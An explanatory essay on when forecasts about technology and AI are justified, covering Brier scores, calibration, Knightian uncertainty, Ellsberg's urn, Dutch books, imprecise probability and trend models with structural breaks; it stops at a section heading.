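# When forecasting technology and AI is justified, and when it fails

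## What makes a forecast justified?

A forecast is a claim about a future quantity or event that people can later check against what happened. People have been forecasting technology for a long time. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* cites a 1937 paper on the prediction of inventions and a 1967 OECD book on technological forecasting. Governments now rely on such forecasts when they plan power grids or write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and companies rely on them when they decide what to build. Because they have to act before they can know whether a forecast was right, they need other grounds for trusting it.

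Three cases give an idea of how varied the subject is.

- Solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, have a price in dollars per watt that people have recorded for decades. Anyone who plans an energy system wants to know where that price will be in ten or twenty years.
- METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The forecaster's problem is how far ahead to extend the trend in this "task horizon".
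- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and many people have put a date on its arrival. It has no past instances, and forecasters disagree about what would count as one.

### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast of the solar price in 2035 is a single figure, such as 10 cents a watt (all numbers here are invented). An interval forecast gives a range and the chance that the truth falls inside it, such as an 80% chance of 6 to 16 cents. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance that the price drops below 12 cents. All three can come from one probability distribution, and the statistician Rob Hyndman defines forecasting as estimating that distribution, according to SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* (2021). A point forecast alone leaves out the spread, which is often what a planner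 most needs. Hyndman says in Monash University's *Forecasts are always wrong (but we need them anyway)* that forecasts are always wrong and the trick is to understand how wrong they can be.

A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else does, such as what a price will be if a large importer imposes a tariff. If the tariff is never imposed, nobody can score the forecast. A scenario describes a possible future and need not include a probability, so it is easier to write than a forecast and much harder to prove wrong. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suspects that switching from probabilities to scenario planning could make matters worse, since scenario writers may assume even more firmly that they know the general form events will take, and may have no way of noticing that none of their scenarios is any good.

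Forecasts should use numbers, even though "likely" or "doubtful" would sound more modest, because people read the words differently. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which people took a "good chance" of cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain.

### How to score a forecaster

The most familiar test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, which is consistent with calibration, but only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions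 from drier ones but set the high probabilities too high.

Calibration is not enough, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes a further criterion for comparing calibrated forecasters, which the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg called *refinement*. Roughly, forecasts are more refined the further they move from the average towards 0 and 1.

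Brier's own score rewards both qualities at once. In the form now common for yes/no questions, write p for the stated probability and x for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of (p − x)² over all the questions, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", so his original scale runs from 0 to 2.) Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same three questions:

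| Question | Happened? | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.040 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No | 30% | 0.090 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 10% | 0.810 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | | 0.272 |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions but still lost badly, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily. He did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, who scores 0.25. But three questions are far too few to prove anything about either of them. Events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten, and one of Ben's questions may have been such a case.

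Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and his has that property. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is p but announces q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe.

A score means little without a baseline, the score that a simple method would have got on the same questions. Ten of the Bureau's rain forecasts scored 0.19 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell them apart could have scored no better than 0.42, by saying 30% each time, so the Bureau's forecasts showed real skill. For quantities such as prices, the usual simple methods are to repeat today's value or take some average, and Makridakis and Taleb (2009) complain that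 "scientific" forecasters often do no better.

How good a forecaster looks can depend on the baseline. ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and "superforecasters", people who placed in the top 2% of forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. By July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with the humans. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute concedes that its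 statistical method for comparing newer AI forecasts with the 2024 round becomes less reliable over time. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), used a harsher baseline, the prediction-market price available to each entrant before answering. By that measure, 442 entrants did worse than they would have by copying the price, and no entrant, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it.

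Waiting for outcomes is slow, so forecasters also run hindcasts. They give a method only the data up to some past date, say 2010, and have it forecast what is now known about 2020. This is a much harder test than fitting past data, because it is often easy to find a model that fits the past, "perhaps too well", as Cranfield University's *Forecasting* (2017) puts it. Hindcasts can still mislead, because the person who picks the method already knows how the decade went and may choose a method that suits it. The problem is worse with AI forecasters, since a language model's training data may contain the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, points out that ForecastBench avoids this by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

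Each of these checks relies on a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the new one. A car insurer might start with all drivers in a city and then narrow the class by age or type of car. There is always some discretion in choosing the class. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which the business can tolerate. They then quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied the superforecasters, on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. That exit could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions, and there is no reason to expect these classes to have the same base rate.

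Whether a forecast is justified also depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it reaches. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review by Fye and coworkers in which about 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those for eleven years or more. But the horizon isn't the only factor. Sempere compares two of Tetlock's results. In Tetlock's early research, expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, yet in a 2023 paper, experts who forecast "slow-motion variables" in world politics over 25 years had a very good Brier score of 0.07. That score isn't comparable with the ForecastBench figures, because a forecaster who always says "no change" may also score very well on things that seldom change.

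### Two standards of justification

Whether a forecast is justified depends on how someone arrived at it, and a single outcome is weak evidence about that. Suppose a weather service gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and over many years it has rained on nine in ten of the days to which the service gave 90%. A neighbour consults a horoscope, says it will stay dry, and turns out to be right. The service's forecast was still the justified one. Over a hundred such days, the service would average a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while a neighbour who kept giving rain zero chance would average 0.90.

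One standard of justification is a tested record on similar questions, and the weather service meets it. Mellers and colleagues call agreement with the facts "correspondence". A tested record is the standard to prefer where one is available, because the listener doesn't have to follow the forecaster's reasoning. Such records tend to be available where feedback is regular and clear. Mellers and colleagues list meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as groups that are well calibrated in their own fields.

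A good track record supports a forecaster's predictions only on similar questions. AI as Normal Technology argues that if someone with a good record on elections announced that aliens will land within a year, nobody should change their mind, since skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. Track records are also hard to interpret when events are rare. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great pandemic each year. The forecaster who says 2% is right, but as long as no pandemic occurs, which can be fifty years, their record is slightly worse than that of a forecaster who says zero.

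Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and one identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to have a 95% chance of ranking the better one first. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and the same arithmetic gives something closer to a hundred thousand, which is still far more than a person could make.

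Where no record exists, a forecast can still meet a different standard, which is coherent use of the evidence at hand. Coherence means that the probabilities obey the rules of probability. For example, a coherent forecaster can't give AGI by 2035 a higher chance than AGI by 2040, because the later date includes the earlier one. People break this constraint, but it is weak, since someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 1% chance and someone who gives it 99% can both be coherent. *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014) quotes a draft in which the philosopher Alan Hájek called it "the scandal of Bayesianism" that no further constraints on subjective probabilities have won wide acceptance. Coherent forecasters also can't discover poor calibration by examining their own beliefs, because a theorem of the statistician Philip Dawid implies that they must expect their forecasts to be well calibrated,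 whatever the world is actually like.

So a forecast's justification depends mostly on the evidence. The symmetry of a fair die is enough evidence to give each face one chance in six, even without past rolls. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the uncertainty about AI catastrophe with a die of which only three faces have been seen, one with a star and two blank. If the die is fair, the chance of a star is between one in six and four in six, and choosing a single figure within that range requires a further assumption about the hidden faces. The dispute over "radical uncertainty" is about whether such assumptions can ever be well founded when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

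Mellers and colleagues report that most studies find only weak links between coherence and accuracy. Yet in some experiments, giving more weight to people who did well on coherence tasks made the group's forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. Two forecasters who both keep passing tests against outcomes must issue similar forecasts, a result Vovk (2023) calls Jeffreys's law in *Logic of subjective probability*. Without outcomes to test against, the 1% and 99% forecasts need not converge.

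### Four conditions

Hyndman's list of what makes something easy to forecast is a good place to start in judging whether evidence supports a forecast about technology. According to SAS, he asks for an understanding of the causes, plenty of data, a future similar to the past, no effect of the forecast on the outcome, and little unexplainable variation. Random variation limits how precise a forecast can be, but an imprecise forecast can still be justified. For example, "one in six" is a vague forecast of a die roll but a fully justified one. Understanding the causes can make up for missing data, as it does with the die. That leaves three conditions, which are enough data or understanding of the causes, a future similar to the past, and no effect of the forecast on the outcome. Technology forecasts need a fourth, about definitions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

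*Does the process stay the same?* A trend is a guide to the future only if the process that produced it keeps operating in the same way. Statisticians formalize this requirement as stationarity. A price, for example, may fall every year, as long as the pattern of the fall persists.

*Are there enough comparable data?* Comparability matters as much as quantity. A thousand price quotes from a single year can be very weak evidence of how prices move over a decade, and there are no past arrivals of AGI to count.

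*Will anyone act on the forecast?* A forecast of weak demand may prompt a firm to advertise, which raises demand and makes the forecast look wrong. Forecasts that change their own outcomes are called "performative", and warnings about dangerous technology are often meant to have this effect. Sempere notes that a forecaster can instead ask how large the risk would be if nobody took precautions, but that this question can't be resolved once people take them.

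*Can the outcome be defined in advance?* Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI", so two people who give different years for it may not disagree. The cost of computation is also hard to define, because someone has to decide whether an 8-bit calculation counts the same as a 64-bit one, and what a company really paid for its chips if the chip-maker was also its investor. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes more work and leaves phrases like "disempowering humanity" about as vague as before.

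## Is radical uncertainty different in kind from risk?

Some economists and philosophers hold that no probability can express certain kinds of uncertainty. If they are right about new technology, more data and better forecasters won't help, because there is no correct probability to estimate. This kind of uncertainty is usually called "radical", or "Knightian" after the economist Frank Knight. Its opposite is "risk", where people know the probabilities or can measure them.

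### Where the distinction comes from

Knight (1921) wanted to explain why firms make profits in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. If firms knew the odds of every outcome, they could treat losses as a fixed cost, as champagne producers do with the share of bottles that burst, and competition would leave no profit. He concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that nobody can measure. To define this uncertainty, he sorted probabilities into three types.

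- *A priori probability* comes from calculation, as with the one-in-six chance for each face of a fair die.
- *Statistical probability* comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from first principles how many buildings will burn down next year, but an insurer can count past fires. The result is less exact, since buildings differ more than throws of a die do.
- *An estimate* has neither basis. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory faces a situation too unusual for a count of similar cases to be much use. He forms a judgment, and then a second judgment about how far to trust the first.

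Knight used "risk" for what calculation or counting can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. He drew the line between them less sharply than his reputation suggests. He called the gap between statistics and estimates a matter of degree, because some basis for comparison almost always exists. People can count how often the same person's judgments have been right, which turns an estimate into a statistical probability. Forecasting tournaments do more or less this. Yet Knight also thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a business judgment is correct.

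Keynes (1937) went further in *The General Theory of Employment*, arguing that there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability about a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. By contrast, he did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he thought life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. When people cannot calculate probabilities they still have to act, he argued, so they assume that the present will continue, trust current prices and copy one another.

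A chance that is not "calculable" can sometimes still be compared with others. Someone in 1937 could not have calculated the chance of a European war, but could sensibly have thought it likelier than a war between Britain and the United States. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, describes Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree, with measurable risk as the special case. So neither of the two economists most often cited for a difference in kind thought that every case was clearly either risk or uncertainty.

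A third limit came from the opposing camp. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage built the standard theory of rational choice with personal probabilities, but he meant it only for what he called small worlds. He explained the idea with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if you can't cross some bridges in advance. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. His son, Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, quotes a passage in which his father admits that even planning a picnic this way is beyond anyone's power. The planner would have to list every combination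 of weather, traffic, food and guests, and work out how each possible plan would turn out in each one.

John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived Knight's distinction in a 2020 book. In a summary also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay explains that they call uncertainty resolvable if someone can look up the answer, or if the outcomes come from a stable process with a known or observable distribution. They call all other uncertainty radical. Kay's main example is Covid-19. In the book, published just as the pandemic spread, he and King had told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019.

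This example is weaker than it looks, because much of its absurdity comes from the detail. Insurers don't estimate the chance that a particular house will burn down on a particular Tuesday either. Past pandemics, though few, give some evidence about the chance of one somewhere in the next twenty years. Kay's complaint about simulations is stronger. Analysts who run a model thousands of times on guessed inputs get a smooth distribution, but it is no better supported than the guesses.

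### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "you can't put a probability on that" may be making one of three very different objections: that the odds are unknown, that nobody can list the outcomes, or that no probability exists.

Unknown odds are the mildest problem. For example, an urn may contain a fixed number of black balls that nobody has counted. A forecaster can still estimate the number or give a range, and will do better after drawing a few balls.

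Outcomes that nobody can list are much harder to deal with. Knight mentions events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment, and Townsend et al. (2024) read his "true uncertainty" as uncertainty about what is possible at all. Kay gives the invention of the wheel as an example of something nobody could have imagined beforehand. The standard patch, described in Meaningness' *The probability of green cheese*, is to lump everything nobody has thought of into "something else happens" and estimate the probability of that.

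A forecaster can estimate the probability of "something else", an outcome missing from the list, by checking how often past lists missed what happened. Suppose a planning office finds that 15 of its last 100 lists of possible outcomes did so. It could reasonably start with a 15% probability that the next list will too. But that probability may be little help in choosing a plan, because Savage's decision theory needs a consequence for every act in every possible state of the world, and nobody can work out what a power station would earn in a future that nobody has described.

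The most radical objection to forecasting, that no probability exists, is also the weakest. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that many people doubt whether a unique event can ever have a probability. Kay goes further and calls it meaningless to give a probability of 0.7 that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, since it either is or isn't. But a die that has been thrown and hidden under a cup also either shows a six or doesn't, and few people would refuse to put the probability of a six at one in six. Knight noticed that identical dice thrown in the same way should land the same way, in which case a future throw may be as settled as the hidden one.

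Most forecasters use a probability to mean how strongly the evidence supports a claim. In that sense, 70% for Philadelphia is a meaningful answer from someone who knows that capitals are often large cities. Given enough such answers, anyone can check that person's calibration. A more careful objection, which still holds, is that the evidence may be too thin to favour any one number over others close to it.

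### Ellsberg's urn

Many people do treat unknown odds differently from known ones. The best-known demonstration comes from Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four gambles pays $100 on certain colours:

| Gamble | Pays $100 on | Winning balls |
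|---|---|---|
| A | red | 30 |
| B | black | unknown, 0 to 60 |
| C | red or yellow | unknown, 30 to 90 |
| D | black or yellow | 60 |

People typically prefer A to B and D to C. Each choice seems sensible by itself, since it picks the gamble with a known number of winning balls. But no single belief about the urn fits both, because preferring A means expecting fewer than 30 black balls, while preferring D means expecting more than 30. For example, a player who expects 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones should prefer A to B, by 30 winning balls to 20, but also C to D, by 70 to 60. Dislike of risk can't explain the pattern either, because every gamble pays $100 or nothing.

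The pattern breaks one of Savage's axioms, under which adding the same prize to both options should not reverse anyone's preference. C is A with an extra prize on yellow, and D is B with the same extra prize. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) replied that many reasonable people neither follow these axioms nor want to, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly.

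That doesn't prove that the choices are wise, and there is an argument that they aren't. A player who dislikes betting on black can toss a coin to choose between black and yellow. If there are b black balls, the chance of winning is half of b/90 plus half of (60 − b)/90, which comes to 30/90 whatever b is. This is the same chance as betting on red. Knight had similarly admitted that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

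But the argument relies on a symmetry between black and yellow, and questions about technology seldom have one. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about energy splits the probability evenly among the possible main sources of electricity in 2100. Fusion gets one half if the options are "fusion" and "not fusion", but a quarter if they are fusion, fission, solar and something else. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either list.

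### Must a rational person have probabilities?

The case for putting a number on everything comes from Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this argument between the world wars. It relies on the "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money whatever happens.

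Suppose each ticket on the urn now pays $90 if it wins, so that every winning ball adds one dollar to its fair price. Clara's fair price for a ticket is the price at which she would either buy or sell it. She is nervous about the unknown colours, so she names $25 for a ticket on black and $25 for one on yellow. For a ticket on "black or yellow" she names $60, because she knows there are 60 such balls.

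A bookmaker buys a black ticket and a yellow ticket from Clara for $50 in total and sells her a "black or yellow" ticket for $60, which leaves her $10 down. If the ball is red, no ticket pays. If it is black or yellow, she collects $90 on the ticket she bought and pays out $90 on one that she sold. She therefore loses $10 in every case. She can prevent this only by naming prices for black and yellow that add up to $60, which is the ordinary rule for adding the probabilities of separate events. De Finetti showed that, in general, prices rule out a guaranteed loss only if the probabilities behind them are coherent.

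Savage reached a similar result from preferences instead of bets. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, he started from six axioms and derived a numerical probability and a utility function, which measures how much a person wants each outcome. By the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman had rejected Knight's distinction outright. Kay quotes him as saying that economists may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

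Kay answers that rational people decline most bets. One reason is that whoever offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it. That is good advice, but it only shows that the offer is evidence about the odds. More importantly, nobody has to name one price for both buying and selling. Clara could buy a ticket on black for up to $25 and sell one for no less than $35, with the same limits for yellow. The bookmaker would then have to pay her $70 for the two tickets that he got for $50 before, and his scheme would lose money.

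Bayesians reply that life forces bets on people. A government that decides against a sea wall has in effect bet on low water. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify the cost. (Their lead author is the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, not the economist.)

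This is right, but "likely enough" is only a threshold. Suppose the wall costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage. On average, the wall pays for itself if the chance of a flood is above 5%. A government that builds it shows that it puts the chance above 5%, but its estimate could be 6% or 60%. So although people have to choose, they often don't need a precise probability to do it.

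### Ranges and levels

Clara's two prices are an example of *imprecise probability*, which replaces the single number with a range. Her highest buying price sets the lower end of her range for black at 25/90, or about 28%, and her lowest selling price sets the upper end at 35/90, or about 39%. Her probability for red is still exactly one third. A range suits someone in the position Knight imagined, who may look into the urn before betting but may not count the balls.

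Ranges also make sense of Ellsberg's choices. Suppose Clara is cautious and judges each gamble by the smallest number of winning balls that her range allows. That number is 30 for A and 25 for B, so she takes A. It is 55 for C and 60 for D, so she takes D. These are the usual choices, and no bookmaker can exploit her as before.

The drawback of a range is that it can leave Clara undecided, for example when someone offers her a black ticket for $30. She can also miss good deals. Suppose a seller offers her a black ticket for $27 and she refuses, since she pays at most $25. The seller then offers a yellow ticket for $27, and she refuses that too. The two tickets would have cost her $54, and she values the pair at exactly $60. Nobody with a single probability for each colour would refuse both, because if black is worth less than $27, yellow must be worth more than $33. Rules exist for choosing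 without a single probability, but they lead to different choices in cases like this.

The ends of the range also need defending. It's not obvious why Clara should stop at 25 balls rather than 24, so some of the false precision has only moved to the ends of the range. A forecaster can also make a range so wide that no evidence could ever count against it, such as 0% to 100%, but a range like that isn't useful.

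Policy analysts who plan for floods or energy supply often grade uncertainty instead of splitting it into two kinds. Walker, Lempert and colleagues use a five-level scale. At the first level, the future is clear enough for a single forecast, and analysts check what happens if that forecast is slightly wrong. At the second, they can describe several futures and give them probabilities. At the third, they can only rank the futures by likelihood, and at the fourth, they can list them but not rank them. At the fifth, they know only that they don't know. The term "deep uncertainty" covers the last two levels.

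The scale usefully separates unknown odds from outcomes that nobody can list. One technology can also sit at several levels. The price of a solar module next year is near the top of the scale, while the industries that cheap electricity might create by 2060 are near the bottom. But the levels are less distinct than they look. Ranking three futures by likelihood, when they cover every possibility, implies that the top one has at least a one in three chance.

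### What happens when forecasters round their numbers

A Dutch book tests only whether a person's probabilities are coherent. Friedman and colleagues tested directly whether forecasters' numbers contain any information. If critics are right that precise probabilities for political events are arbitrary, rounding them should not reduce accuracy, and might even improve it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

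The data came from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the superforecasters. They cover 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Most of these forecasts were estimates in Knight's sense, since the sponsors did not try to pick questions that suited statistical models.

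Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Three bins roughly match the "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence of intelligence reports. With three bins, a forecast of 90% becomes 83.3%, and if the event happens the squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.028. They then compared the Brier scores before and after. Forecasts on the same question are not independent, so they averaged within each question, which leaves an effective sample of 380, not 888,328. The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score:

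| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their scores were already close to zero, so a small rise was a large percentage increase. Their median losses were still large, at 10%, 55% and 142%. For forecasters as a whole, the average loss of 1.9% with seven bins was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the median loss of 1.2% was.

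So the numbers did carry information, but their useful precision was limited. On the average question, rounding did no detectable harm once there were about six bins. The average superforecaster could make use of about eleven. These results don't support distinguishing 62% from 63%. Rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% made the average score worse but slightly improved the median, so for ordinary forecasters, fine distinctions near 0 and 100% may not add much useful information. That is a problem for debates about new technology, where people often argue over small chances of very large effects.

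The test had limits, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were volunteers, and none of them forecast in words, since the rounding came afterwards. But it is strong evidence against the view that a probability for a one-off political event carries no information. Keynes listed war among the things with no calculable probability, and the tournament's forecasters didn't calculate their probabilities either. They used judgment, and their forecasts proved informative when checked against what happened.

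These forecasts are much weaker evidence about novel technology. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and none looked several years ahead. Most of the world stays the same over that time, so a forecaster can start from the present situation and ask how often such situations change in a few months, but someone forecasting the effects of a machine that nobody has built has no such starting point.

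The tournament's design also excluded the hardest kind of uncertainty, which concerns outcomes nobody has thought of. Each question had to be precise enough for a judge to record the outcome, so someone had to think of the possible outcomes before anyone could forecast them. In Savage's terms, the organisers had divided a large world into 380 small ones. The forecasters' success shows that people can handle unknown odds, but not how they cope when the possible outcomes are also unknown.

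Finally, repeating the test with 380 questions about the world twenty years ahead would take twenty years, by which time many of the forecasters would have retired and their methods would be out of date. Forecasters can partly avoid this delay by breaking a distant question into nearer ones, such as whether a pilot plant will open next year. A good record on the nearer questions would deserve trust, but the link between the pilot plant and the distant outcome would still be an untested estimate.

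## What has to stay the same for the past to guide the future?

Even when a technology's past guides its future, levels such as price rarely stay the same. Solar modules once cost many times what they do now, so averaging their prices since 1980 would give a poor forecast of next year's price. The rate at which the price falls is more likely to stay the same.

In the strict sense, a series is stationary if its average and spread stay constant over time, so that any stretch looks much like any other. The econometricians Castle and Hendry argue in *Seeing into the Future* (2019) that forecasters cannot assume the quantities economists observe are stationary. Prices and outputs drift or jump, so it matters whether a figure comes from 1935 or 1995.

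A series that isn't stationary can still have stationary growth. Take a price that goes from 100 to 90, then 81, then 73 in successive years. The price keeps changing, but it always falls by about 10% a year. The fall could also be 4% one year and 15% the next, as long as it keeps varying around the same average by about the same amount. The forecaster predicts the yearly changes and applies them in turn to the latest price to get future prices.

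Small errors in growth forecasts also compound. If someone forecasts growth of 30% a year and actual growth is 33%, each year's forecast looks fine, but after 20 years the true level is 58% above the forecast. Castle and Hendry therefore advise checking the levels that a set of growth forecasts implies.

### Two kinds of trend

There are two standard ways to write down a steady trend with some noise. In both, y is the logarithm of the price, which turns a constant percentage change into a straight line, and μ is the average change per year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set them side by side:

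- Fixed trend: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)
- Random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The last term in each equation is a random shock. Under a fixed trend, a shock affects only the year it occurs. If a factory strike pushes this year's price 20% above the trend line, next year's price should be back near the line. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock carries over into every later year. A new manufacturing process that every firm adopts is more like this, since nobody goes back to the old one. Written out from the beginning, the random walk is y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t), which is the fixed trend plus every shock so far.

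The two models give similar central forecasts but very different errors. If the forecaster knows μ exactly, the typical error of a fixed trend is the same at every horizon. In a random walk it grows with the square root of the horizon, so a forecast four years out is typically twice as far off as a forecast for next year. (It isn't four times as far off, because some of the shocks cancel.) Suppose a module costs $1.00 today, exactly on its trend, and the price falls by roughly 10% a year with shocks of about 10%:

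| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, fixed trend | 95% range, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cents | 74–110 cents | 74–110 cents |
| 4 | 67 cents | 55–82 cents | 45–99 cents |
| 25 | 8 cents | 7–10 cents | 3–22 cents |

In practice nobody knows the slope μ exactly, and under either model an error in μ adds a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon.

It's often hard to tell from the data whether the random walk or the fixed trend is the right model. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk for technology costs because on average it forecasts better, especially over short horizons, but most of their series are too short for the standard statistical test between the two. Castle and Hendry give an example that favours the fixed trend. They forecast GDP from 1990 onwards with both models, and almost all the outcomes up to 2016 fell within the fixed trend's narrow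 range, while the random walk's range was too wide. They still warn against fixed trends in general, because a computer calculates the range assuming the model is correct, so the range may be narrow only because of the choice of equation.

### When the trend itself changes

Both equations treat μ as permanent. A structural break is a lasting change in the process, after which the old μ or the old level no longer applies. Castle and Hendry give two British examples. The birth rate dropped sharply after oral contraception arrived, and coal output fell from 250 million tonnes a year to almost nothing. Wars and policy changes also cause breaks.

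Some breaks do much more damage to forecasts than others. In the 1990s, Hendry and another econometrician, Michael Clements, classified the sources of forecast error and identified sudden shifts in a variable's average level, which they call location shifts, as the main cause of forecast failure. If a series only becomes noisier, forecasts miss by more, but in both directions. But if its average drops from 100 to 80 and the forecaster keeps predicting 100, every forecast is about 20 too high. A change in a trend's growth rate is a location shift in the growth rate instead of the level, and if nobody corrects for it, the error in the level grows every year.

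A model that described the past very well can forecast worst after a lasting change in conditions. Suppose a firm's sales have hovered around 100 for years, with half of any gap between sales and 100 closing each year. Dora has worked this out, so when sales are 104 she forecasts 102. Emil knows nothing about the firm and repeats the latest figure. Dora's forecasts are more accurate for years. Then a rival opens across the road, and sales drop to 80 and stay there. Dora forecasts 90 for each of the next two years, while Emil correctly forecasts 80. If nine tenths of the gap had closed each year before the rival opened, Dora would have forecast 98 and been even further off.

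Most standard economic models share Dora's problem, because they assume a return to some long-run level or path. Castle and Hendry plot a series of two-year forecasts of US GDP through the recession that began in 2008. The forecasts keep pointing back up towards the old path while GDP falls, and the errors persist until near the bottom of the slump. Castle and Hendry call this a "hedgehog" graph, because the forecasts stick out from the line for actual GDP like spines.

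This makes track records harder to use. Dora, unlike Emil, understood how the firm's sales had worked. Castle and Hendry conclude that when unpredictable shifts occur, how well a model forecasts is not necessarily linked to how close it is to the truth. A method may forecast well during such a shift only because it quickly stops relying on old data.

Dora can correct for this by re-anchoring her forecasts to the latest data. If she forecast 90 and sales were 80, she can subtract the 10 from her next forecast and get 80. When Castle and Hendry forecast UK GDP one step ahead over 2008–2012, a method that adapts in this way had much smaller errors than a conventional one. But re-anchoring also makes forecasts jumpier. If a strike cuts sales to 80 for a single year, the same correction leads Dora to forecast 70 for the next, just as sales recover. From one new figure, she can't tell whether a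 strike or the rival cut her sales. One compromise is to average several methods. In Castle and Hendry's simulations, an average of an economic model, an adaptive method and a very simple one often came close to the best result.

None of these methods can foresee a break, and Castle and Hendry say that no known method protects against a shift that comes after the forecast. This matters less to someone who issues a new forecast every quarter, because the damage lasts a quarter or two. But a company that builds a power station based on a 20-year price forecast can't undo the investment by revising the forecast once construction is underway.

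Most of this evidence comes from national economies, and technology may be easier to forecast. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in their cost histories, but judged that they were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

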